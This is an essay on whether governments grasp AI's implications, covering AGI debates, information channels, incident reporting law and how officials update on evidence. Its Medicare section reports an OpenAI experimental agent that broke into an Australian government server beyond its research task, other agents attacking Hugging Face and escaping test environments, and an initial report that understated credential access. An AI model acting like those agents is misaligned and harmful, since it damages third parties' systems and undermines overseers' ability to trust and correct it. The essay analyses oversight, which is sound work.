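# Whether governments and the wider world have understood the societal implications of AI

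## The claim, and what would count as understanding

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do work for which people use thought and judgement. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, AI has gone from a minor concern of governments to a significant part of national security, employment policy and diplomacy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several rivals say more or less openly that they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some of their staff expect AGI to be followed by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Some also fear a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct them. These expectations have led to a common complaint that governments,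 especially those of the United States and China, have not understood what is coming.

Some of the trouble comes from inconsistent vocabulary, since an official can reject AGI under one definition and accept it under another. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets a much higher threshold, describing a hypothetical state in which AI exceeds human cognitive skill in every domain. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft put the mark at $100 billion in profits, according to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as a name for AI in general, and the news site Common Dreams, in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026), had to explain that an executive who wrote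 of superintelligence did not mean it in the president's sense.

### Who makes the claim

The American version dates mostly from 2024 and 2025. An opinion piece in TIME in October 2024 argued that policymakers in Washington had mostly dismissed AGI as marketing or a figure of speech. Its main evidence was a Senate hearing the month before, where Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified that the gap between insiders and the public was widest on AGI. But she was comparing insiders with the public, not with senators, and Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said that AGI was very far from science fiction and cited forecasts of one to three years. The piece is fair evidence of how Washington looked to advocates in 2024, though it includes Blumenthal as an exception.

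Mark Beall, who had worked on AI at the Pentagon, repeated the charge in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (May 2025), a talk to technologists. He said that many people in Washington either did not know that AGI might come soon or discounted the possibility. He partly blamed his listeners, some of whom had long avoided Washington because they feared that talk of AGI would speed up the race.

The claim about China is usually made with the slang term "AGI-pilled", which means convinced that AGI is near and will change society profoundly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said on a podcast in December 2025 that China did not strike him as AGI-pilled. He was glad, because he feared what Beijing might do if it became convinced late. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, sets his remark beside a Chinese policy text that encourages work towards AGI. The Wire China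 calls the view that China is not AGI-pilled a misconception, but analysts still dispute the significance of Chinese policy texts like this one.

Complaints that legislators don't understand technology predate current AI. Rusbridger's October 2026 column, *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, recounts embarrassing questions from congressional hearings. Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 how a free product could sustain a business, and Representative Steve King asked the head of Google about an iPhone, which Apple makes. Rusbridger adds the financial derivatives of 2008, which few British MPs understood, and bulk surveillance, which a defence secretary struggled to explain after Edward Snowden's disclosures of 2013. In both of these cases, nearly all the experts worked for the institutions that needed oversight, and this is the strongest part of his argument. He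 has less evidence about AI itself. His hearing anecdotes all predate ChatGPT, and to count the MPs with relevant expertise he asked ChatGPT, which named one out of 650. Legislators vote on medicines and aircraft without being able to make either. For AI too, they need to be able to consult experts and judge what those experts tell them.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told Reuters that no government was ready for the changes AI would bring (*Governments worldwide are way behind on AI, says Bill Gates*, The Straits Times, 2026). By December he was "stunned at the lack of societal awareness", including among economists, who he said were reasoning from the examples of personal computers and railways (*Bill Gates Warns AI Race Creates Dangerous Global Cognitive Risks*, Asianet Newsable). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an investor in Anthropic, went further. He told the BBC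 that governments had become more aware, but that none had realised what would happen in the next few years (*'Extinction in few years'*, Hindustan Times). Tallinn expects human extinction within that time unless governments act, so a government could meet his standard of understanding only by coming to share his forecast, which is a lot to require.

### The opposite complaint

Other critics think that governments have believed too much. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, O'Shaughnessy (2023) noted that the idea of superintelligence had already reached the British prime minister Rishi Sunak, President Joe Biden, congressional hearings and the UN Security Council. He thought leaders had picked up the idea without noticing its assumptions, especially that more data and computing power would keep producing better systems.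 He wanted them to ask whether fear of superintelligence drew attention from existing harms, and whether it was used to justify costly measures such as licences to train models. He also asked whether it moved decisions into security forums, where civil society and poorer countries are absent.

The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so large and vague that it took priority over everything else. It said that both the Biden and the Trump administrations had used investment, executive authority and regulatory inaction to push American firms ahead. On this account, a government is as likely to overestimate a technology as to overlook it. The institute also pointed to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars, partly out of fear of Japan, for advances in AI that did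 not arrive.

O'Shaughnessy's questions have held up better than his doubts about technical progress. Jerry Kaplan, a lecturer at Stanford, calls the danger of extinction "made-up" but has argued that something like AGI may already exist, as he discussed with Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* (September 2026). His kind of scepticism is about what capable systems will do, and no longer about whether anyone can build them. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, from the same autumn, objects instead to treating the people who make the technology as the natural authorities on its dangers.

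Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both of Princeton University, have worked out the fullest alternative. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reduce the thesis to a causal chain: a laboratory develops a capability, companies turn it into products, organisations change how they work, and only then does society feel the effect. On this account, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so governments can intervene at each step and need to worry less about the speed of research. They argue that AI is still a more serious challenge for policymakers because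 nobody can predict its social effects, and policymakers will have to react quickly to things they did not foresee.

This case is stronger on work than on security. The journalist Derek Thompson praised the essay and then asked what would follow if it were wrong. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers need not wait for organisations to reorganise. Their argument on misuse rests on whether defenders gain more than attackers from a new tool, and on how much governments invest in defence. The following summer, agents that OpenAI was still training or testing attacked computers unrelated to their task, according to an investigation by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recounted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. This harm came before any release, which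 also challenges the causal chain. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running agents on machines with a route to the internet is already a form of deployment, but then the stage that officials ought to watch begins inside the laboratory. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors.

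### Awareness, belief, planning and action

Both camps accuse governments of misunderstanding AI, so "understanding" needs a definition that is neutral between them. It helps to break understanding into four steps that an outsider can observe.

Awareness means that the responsible officials have heard that AGI, superintelligence or loss of control may come, and can say roughly what each would involve. Evidence of it appears in speeches, hearings and briefings. An official has a considered belief if they can give reasons for their view of how likely these things are and how large their effects would be. Blumenthal's remark about one to three years proves awareness, but he was quoting someone else's forecast, so it is weaker evidence of what he himself expected. Planning that reflects the belief appears in budgets, staffing, exercises and economic projections that would look different if officials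 believed something else. Action is a binding measure such as a law, a regulation or a treaty.

The steps do not always come in order. Washington restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but this is poor evidence of any belief about AGI, because a government that cared only about holding back a rival would do the same. The Strategic Computing Initiative was planned and funded on a belief that turned out to be wrong. Economists use the term "revealed belief" for what an institution's budgets, forecasts or investments imply that it expects, whatever its leaders say. Revealed belief is often better evidence than a speech, because leaders can give speeches without committing resources.

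Three lags measure how long the passage takes:

- The information lag is the time from an event or discovery to the moment when someone tells the responsible officials of it.
- The recognition lag is the time from the first credible expert warning to official acknowledgement that the matter is serious.
- The response lag is the time from official acknowledgement to the first binding measure.

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of dates, most of all for recognition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Sunak spoke of the threat in 2023, so counting from the book gives Britain a recognition lag of nine years. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who later won a Nobel prize, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Treating his departure as the first credible warning gives a lag of less than a year. The next government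 can also withdraw an acknowledgement.

### What inaction can mean

A government may have passed no law on advanced AI because it is ignorant of the problem, because it heard the warnings and disagreed with them, or because it accepted them but was unable to act. The absence of a law does not show which of these explanations is correct.

The AI companies offer a useful comparison because nobody supposes that their chief executives lack information. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* reports Hinton's belief that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman understand the risks but would rather have the money. Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* points to competition instead. It argues that a company that holds a model back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so none wants to slow down first, even if all agree that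 a slowdown would be safer. On either account, people can know a great deal about AI's risks and still continue developing it.

The events of September 2026 show the disagreement most clearly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking for embedded inspectors and a coordinated limit on the pace of progress. Within three days President Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express, and he also said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He appears to think AI is enormously important but to deny that it is dangerous. China's state-run newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese development and preserve American hegemony, as quoted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay. Both objections require some knowledge of the proposal, but they are little guide to how closely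 anyone had studied the evidence behind it.

The best evidence that governments are unable to act comes from policies that people already agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people who see AI as a normal technology and people who don't both support transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety research, yet as of May 2026 the two had seen no concrete federal action on any of these. They blame veto points and procedures that have accumulated over decades. Governments also face a technical obstacle. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that governments will probably try to control the speed of AI development in the near future, but that no one yet knows what this would mean in practice or how to enforce it.

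These explanations lead to different predictions. If officials are ignorant, they will do badly when asked to restate the warnings, and a good briefing or a public incident should change their conduct. If they disagree, they can restate the warnings and say why they reject them, and their budgets should fit their own view. If they are unable to act, there should be bills, drafts and negotiations that stall. A real government will show some of each. Beall said that some people in Washington had not heard of the possibility, some discounted it, and some told him it was too late to stop the race.

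### A yardstick when experts disagree

Testing whether officials hold a considered belief requires a standard other than agreement with the experts, because experts disagree. In an interview with Mounk, *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, the philosopher describes "spectacular levels of disagreement" about AI, even on relatively basic matters.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports estimates gathered by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of experts. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, while superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction, gave 2047. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th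 percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In another 2026 publication, the institute cautioned that its median expert substantially underestimates progress, judging by recent benchmark results.

People closer to the laboratories expect much earlier dates. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028, as The Decoder reported in May 2026. Rodriguez repeats what seems to be the same forecast but omits the odds, saying only that it could happen "as soon as next year", so an official who hears only her version doesn't learn how likely Clark thought it was. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo,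 a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated in April 2026 that the length of the tasks that leading models can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. By contrast, in a March 2025 survey of nearly five hundred researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, cited by the AI Now Institute, 76 per cent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The models those researchers knew are now long out of date.

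Part of the gap arises because Clark and the institute's panel were predicting different things. An AI could build its successor without outperforming the best professionals in every office occupation, so both could turn out right. Estimates of danger differ even when the question is the same. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent, Hinton has given 10 to 20 per cent, and Kaplan ranks the possibility alongside an alien landing. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued since July 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy, according to *At a glance*, an index of their essays.

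Tallinn would consider an official who adopted the June panel's median date complacent, while O'Shaughnessy would consider the same official credulous. A fairer test is whether the official knows the range of expert views, can explain why informed people differ, and can name the evidence that would change his or her mind. A government would need plans for more than one outcome, including at least one for rapid change within a few years and one for change over decades. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that disagreement over when transformative AI will arrive, and in what form, tempts governments to delay, and that delay has its own risks. LawAI, a legal research organisation, defines transformative AI as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The argument rests on a few assumptions, including a real possibility that such AI will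 appear within ten years.

A convinced sceptic can reject that assumption. O'Shaughnessy would add that attention is scarce, and that every hour a ministry spends on an unlikely future is taken from its work on present harms. This objection matters for how much a government should spend on the early scenario, which the test leaves open. It is a weaker argument against having such a plan at all, since Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject talk of imminent superintelligence, also want governments to build up their capacity to absorb shocks that nobody can foresee. A more serious problem is that the test may be too easy, because a ministry could pass by commissioning two scenarios and filing them away. The plans count only if new evidence would lead the government to shift money, staff or legal powers.

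## How information about AI reaches governments

Most new evidence about advanced AI originates in the companies that build it. Officials get it from developers' publications, state testing bodies, scientific reviews, legislative advisers, lobbyists and, increasingly, AI systems themselves. Some leaders also hear from scientists in person, as members of China's Politburo do at their study sessions. These routes differ in speed and in what information is lost.

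### What developers disclose

Most officials never see a fuller account of a model than its system card, in which the developer describes what the model can do, how staff tested it for dangerous abilities and which safeguards they added. Developers usually publish the card when they release the model, which by then may be many months old. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and published its system card in March 2023. During those seven months, only OpenAI's staff, partners and some invited testers knew what the model could do.

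The developer also chooses the tests, decides which results to publish and writes the interpretation. Because the card accompanies a release, a model that a company keeps for its own use may never get one. An OpenAI model that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 was experimental and internal-only, according to a company statement reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI did not intend to release the model and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products.

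Information about accidents takes a separate route. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning conduct by a model that its developer did not intend, together with six cases. Cases that affect a third party go on what the company calls its "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. For these cases the company promises an initial notice "as soon as possible", so the incidents that matter most to outsiders can be the last to become public. Delaying publication is sound security practice, because announcing a security flaw before it is fixed invites attackers, but it does not justify a delay in privately telling the organisation whose system has the flaw.

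### Government testing bodies

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States built a counterpart inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits the administration's preferred term for AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order has made that term standard in official communications.

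Unlike a system card, these bodies give officials measurements made by people who do not work for the developer, and can do so before a model is released. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Companies grant this access voluntarily and decide when outsiders can test a model. The institutes then choose what to disclose. When the British institute published its first results in May 2024, it gave the five models colour names, so a member of Parliament could learn that a model had worrying abilities but not which company had made it.

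The American channel has narrowed since then. CAISSI has stopped publishing its regular safety assessments, according to *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a news report reposted by HeadTopics. It receives $10 million a year, much less than its British counterpart. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally, and critics fear that politics could alter or mute the findings. The report adds that the government has no standard process for testing how safely AI agents operate. Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, notes that earlier methods checked only the final outcome, such as whether an agent had booked a flight.

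CAISSI may still be testing AI models even if it has stopped publishing results. It helped to write federal guidance on AI incidents that appeared in October, so it is still working, and the White House may be receiving results that nobody else sees. In that case, Congress, the states and allied governments have lost information they relied on. The administration's newer arrangement may likewise inform the White House but not the others. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an order asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release. But the White House did not publish the voluntary testing framework that it completed in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Because the arrangement is built around release dates, it also doesn't cover models that a company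 never plans to release.

### Scientific reviews and advice to legislatures

After a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, some thirty governments backed the International AI Safety Report, a review of the research literature by about a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It gives a ministry without its own specialists a reliable account of what researchers agree and disagree about, but it takes a long time to write. Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it appeared in January 2025, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were good enough for Bengio to add a note on what had changed. The panel has since issued shorter updates between editions. These help with the delay, but the reviewers still depend mostly on published research, which covers few of the systems that companies have not released.

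Most technical experts in government work for the executive, which puts legislatures at a further disadvantage. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to have experts of its own. Six senators and six representatives, drawn equally from the two parties, governed it. Committees asked it for studies, and its staff set out the options without recommending one. It produced about 750 reports, some of which the administration of the day disliked. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who concluded that a near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office sent it to outside reviewers and kept it in print.

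A new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, when it cost a little over $20 million a year. Critics had said it was slow and duplicated the work of others. No single body replaced it. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes short briefings. The Government Accountability Office, whose main job is auditing, set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. Congress also draws on the National Academies, think tanks and fellows paid by outside organisations. It never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so it could reopen it by funding it again. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

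A revived office might not keep up with AI. The original office's larger studies took a year or two, longer than most leading models stay current. Technology assessment also faces a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980 and that is now named after him. Nobody can foresee a technology's effects well while it is new, and by the time the effects are plain, the technology is hard to change. The better argument for such an office is that permanent staff who had already spent years on a subject could tell a committee within days whether a company's claim was plausible. Britain and Germany still have parliamentary offices of this kind.

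Many people in Washington now ask AI about policy questions. In April 2026 Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reported a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. It found that 27 per cent said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. That puts AI level with experts and web searches. Six in ten use it at least once a day. They most often use it for background research on policies and issues (42 per cent), writing and editing (40 per cent) and brainstorming (34 per cent). Republicans are more likely than Democrats to use it daily (69 per cent against 57 per cent) and less likely to avoid it altogether (5 per cent against 13 per cent).

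Axios did not publish the sampling method or the response rate, so the rise from 17 to 27 per cent is more informative than either figure alone, provided that Penta asked similar people both times. The question also covered any topic, and a staff member who uses AI to summarise a farm bill learns little about where AI is heading. Daily use shows people what current products can do, but not what unreleased models can do, and a chatbot that does not search the web has no information about events after its training. Congress might also regulate the companies that supply these tools, so a legislature that relies on the tools has reason to check whether the companies slant the answers, though the survey contains no evidence that they do.

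### Lobbying and the "AI race"

Lobbyists are often quicker than any of these sources. They give officials a clear, free account of what is coming and a list of things to do about it, but leave out whatever weakens their case. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the most successful of these accounts, that the United States is in a race with China and must win it. The New Yorker later reported that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on American innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The day after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page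 newspaper advertisement telling him that America "Must Win the AI War".

OpenAI's advice to the administration on its 2025 AI Action Plan mentioned China more than thirty times. The company argued that competition with China justified building data centres faster, using more AI in government and loosening copyright rules on training data. The first line of the published plan described the United States as in a race for global dominance in AI. A political fund launched by Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also raised over $100 million to back candidates who favour the industry's agenda.

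None of this proves that companies planted the idea of a race. American fears date from 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Transformer accepts that some of the people who talk of a race believe in it. Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the idea. Anthropic has used it to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, which Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, calls misguided. The Biden administration cited the race when it restricted exports, and the Trump administration has cited it to support deregulation and selling American technology abroad. Despite these disagreements over policy, the idea does seem to shape what officials ask. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, write that one of the questions they hear most often in Washington is who is winning. An official who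 starts with that question will learn more about Chinese chips than about whether anyone can control the systems that run on them.

Like commercial lobbyists, the foundation Open Philanthropy is an interested party. It is concerned with global catastrophes, and it funded CSET and RAND, two research centres that appear to have influenced the Biden administration. It also supported fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation gave OpenAI $30 million in its early years, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder. Advice from the foundation and the groups it funds is less obviously commercial than a Scale AI advertisement, but it also comes from people with a settled view of what AI will do.

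### An 83-day delay in Australia

In the Medicare case, the delay before information reached the government can be measured unusually exactly. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the national health insurance system. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server and opened files that were not public. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

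The usual figure of 84 days between the break-in and OpenAI's notice to the government runs from 18 June in California time to 10 September in Australian time. Emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order, make it possible to measure the interval in a single time zone.

| Date (Australian Eastern time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
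|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Security staff at Services Australia notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and tell the national signals agency | 88 |
| 17 September | The responsible minister's senior advisers get a briefing | 90 |
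| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the break-in for up to 54 of the 92 days. The company discovered it only because its agents attacked another firm, Hugging Face, in July, which led it to search its records of earlier training and testing. It then kept the news to itself for at least 29 days, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The news was with the Australian government for the last nine days. OpenAI had sent it to an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day and which attracted hoaxes.

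OpenAI had a more direct channel to the government than the email. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Altman about a week before it was sent, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the break-in by then. At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had learnt "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

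The content also changed. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, the passwords and keys that open other parts of a system. Eight days later, a written submission for the minister repeated this and rated the incident "low impact". According to IT-Online's summary, the company's public statement at the end of September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The minister had received the developer's initial assessment, which her own agency was still checking against the logs.

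Officials also classified the event as an ordinary software flaw. They did not consult the AI Safety Institute, which exists to understand incidents like this, until an aide to the minister suggested it, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The same office learned about six other OpenAI incidents from the news. The head of information security at Services Australia also planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement.

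OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the intrusion and the response. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the hack minor, but an agent that had done something much worse on the same server could have gone unnoticed for just as long, unless the damage had been visible from outside.

### Reporting duties and embedded evaluators

Governments can require developers to report incidents. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models after learning of it. In October 2026 the Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information about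 agents that had escaped their test environments. ASPI's *Alleged Chinese spies courted Australian officials on LinkedIn* (2026), a weekly digest from an Australian research institute, calls this the first enforcement test of those rules. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and testing. If they are right, developers do not have to report incidents during that work, which is where the newest models are used.

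California's law has been in force since January 2026. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, so the law covers systems that the public never sees. However, the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, mostly as events involving death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe, so the Medicare break-in probably would not have qualified. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027.

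The United States has nothing comparable at the federal level. Guidance that CAISSI wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency includes notifying the government among ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The accord on controls and audits that six companies signed at the White House in September isn't legally binding, as a former official argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Federal agencies can still demand information after the fact. ASPI notes a press report that the Federal Trade Commission has sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of about fifty pages each, partly about safety incidents.

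Australia has promised to make AI companies report incidents, but does not require it yet. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case. According to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, companies would have to report at once when their models "go rogue". The recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is weaker, saying that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date. Legislation is due in 2027.

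If a strict five-day rule had applied to the Medicare case, Services Australia would have heard by 17 August, at least 24 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because the five days start when the company finds out. It could even make matters slightly worse, since a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason not to look very hard. Australia's plan to give some protection from penalties to companies that report promptly would weaken that incentive. Early reports will also contain mistakes, as OpenAI's email apparently did, so companies should also be required to correct them.

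The embedded evaluators Amodei asked for in September might shorten the earlier period. The American nuclear regulator already stations resident inspectors at every operating power plant. An evaluator inside an AI company could see a model while only the staff were using it, and ask what its agents had been doing. But OpenAI's own staff had full access and still missed the break-in until they searched back through what the company describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". An outside evaluator would need software that flags suspicious conduct as it happens, access to internal-only models and the right to inform a government without the company's permission. No law now in force in Europe or California requires a company to admit an evaluator on those terms.

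## How officials change their minds when shown evidence

An official who receives a warning about AI still has to decide how far to believe it. Updating means changing the probability one gives a claim after seeing evidence, and the usual standard for doing this correctly is Bayes' rule. Economists and psychologists compare how people update with what the rule prescribes.

### Bayes' rule and the discounted warning

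The rule is easiest to apply with odds. A probability of 5 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 19, one chance that the claim is true for every nineteen that it is false. To update, an official multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

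Several pieces of moderately good evidence can together change an official's mind. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that people will lose control of some AI system within ten years. She then hears three independent warnings, each three times as likely to be given if this will happen as if it won't. Each warning triples her odds, to 3 to 19 (about 14 per cent) after the first, 9 to 19 (about 32 per cent) after the second and 27 to 19 (about 59 per cent) after the third.

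A colleague who also starts at 5 per cent hears the same warnings, but thinks they come from companies that profit when their products sound powerful. He thinks the companies would say much the same either way, so he treats each warning as only 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. After all three warnings he is at about 8 per cent, and at that rate he would need seventeen to pass 50 per cent. Both officials have followed the rule correctly. An outsider who notices only that the second official's estimate has barely changed cannot tell whether he reasons badly or distrusts his sources.

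A company has an interest in saying that its model is safe, so an official who discounts warnings about AI as self-interested but accepts the company's reassurances is not following Bayes' rule. Self-interest is also a weaker objection to someone who gave up a job to speak, as Geoffrey Hinton did when he left Google.

This example works only if the three warnings are independent. If they all rest on the same test results, the second and third add nothing, and the first official should have stopped at 14 per cent. This is a practical problem with AI because much of what officials hear comes from a few developers. A laboratory's report, a newspaper article about the report and a think-tank briefing that cites the article may amount to one warning. Two honest people can also disagree long after seeing the same evidence because they started from different estimates. An official who began at 0.1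 per cent would still be below 3 per cent after three strong, independent warnings.

### How much weight officials give to a new study

Most experiments on officials ask about quantities, such as how far a programme raises school enrolment. Bayes' rule then produces a weighted average of the old estimate and the new result:

*new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)*

The value of *k* is 0 for someone who ignores the study and 1 for someone who adopts its result. If beliefs and errors follow a bell curve, the correct *k* is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the study's result. People should therefore change their beliefs more when they were less sure to begin with or when the study is more precise.

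Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied how 764 Brazilian officials, about half of them mayors, from 579 municipalities responded to evidence. At conferences in 2017 and 2018, they asked each official to predict how much an early-childhood programme would improve children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. They then offered the result of one of four trials, from Jamaica, Colombia, Michigan and the United States as a whole. Each official had 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and, on average, was willing to give up 45 of them to see a result.

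Officials who saw a study's result gave it about a third of the weight and their own earlier view the other two-thirds. They gave the first study a weight of about 0.37 and the second about 0.26. The second weight should be somewhat lower, because a person who has read one study is less uncertain than before. By the formula above, someone who gives 0.37 to one study should give about 0.27 to another that is equally precise, which is close to the officials' 0.26. This is only a rough check, since Hjort and colleagues asked for a single best guess and did not measure how sure anyone was.

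Officials also varied widely around the average. About 28 per cent did not change their beliefs, 15 per cent moved away from the study's result, and 13 per cent overshot it. Rounding explains part of this, because officials could report their beliefs only in steps of 0.1 standard deviations, so a change from 0.46 to 0.54 would have looked like no change.

The Brazilian officials gave more weight to large trials than to small ones, though the difference was probably smaller than Bayes' rule would require. They did not give more weight to trials in Colombia and Jamaica than to American ones. This surprised the researchers, who had expected mayors to learn more from countries with incomes closer to Brazil's. Judging whether evidence from elsewhere applies to one's own case is a different skill from judging its quality.

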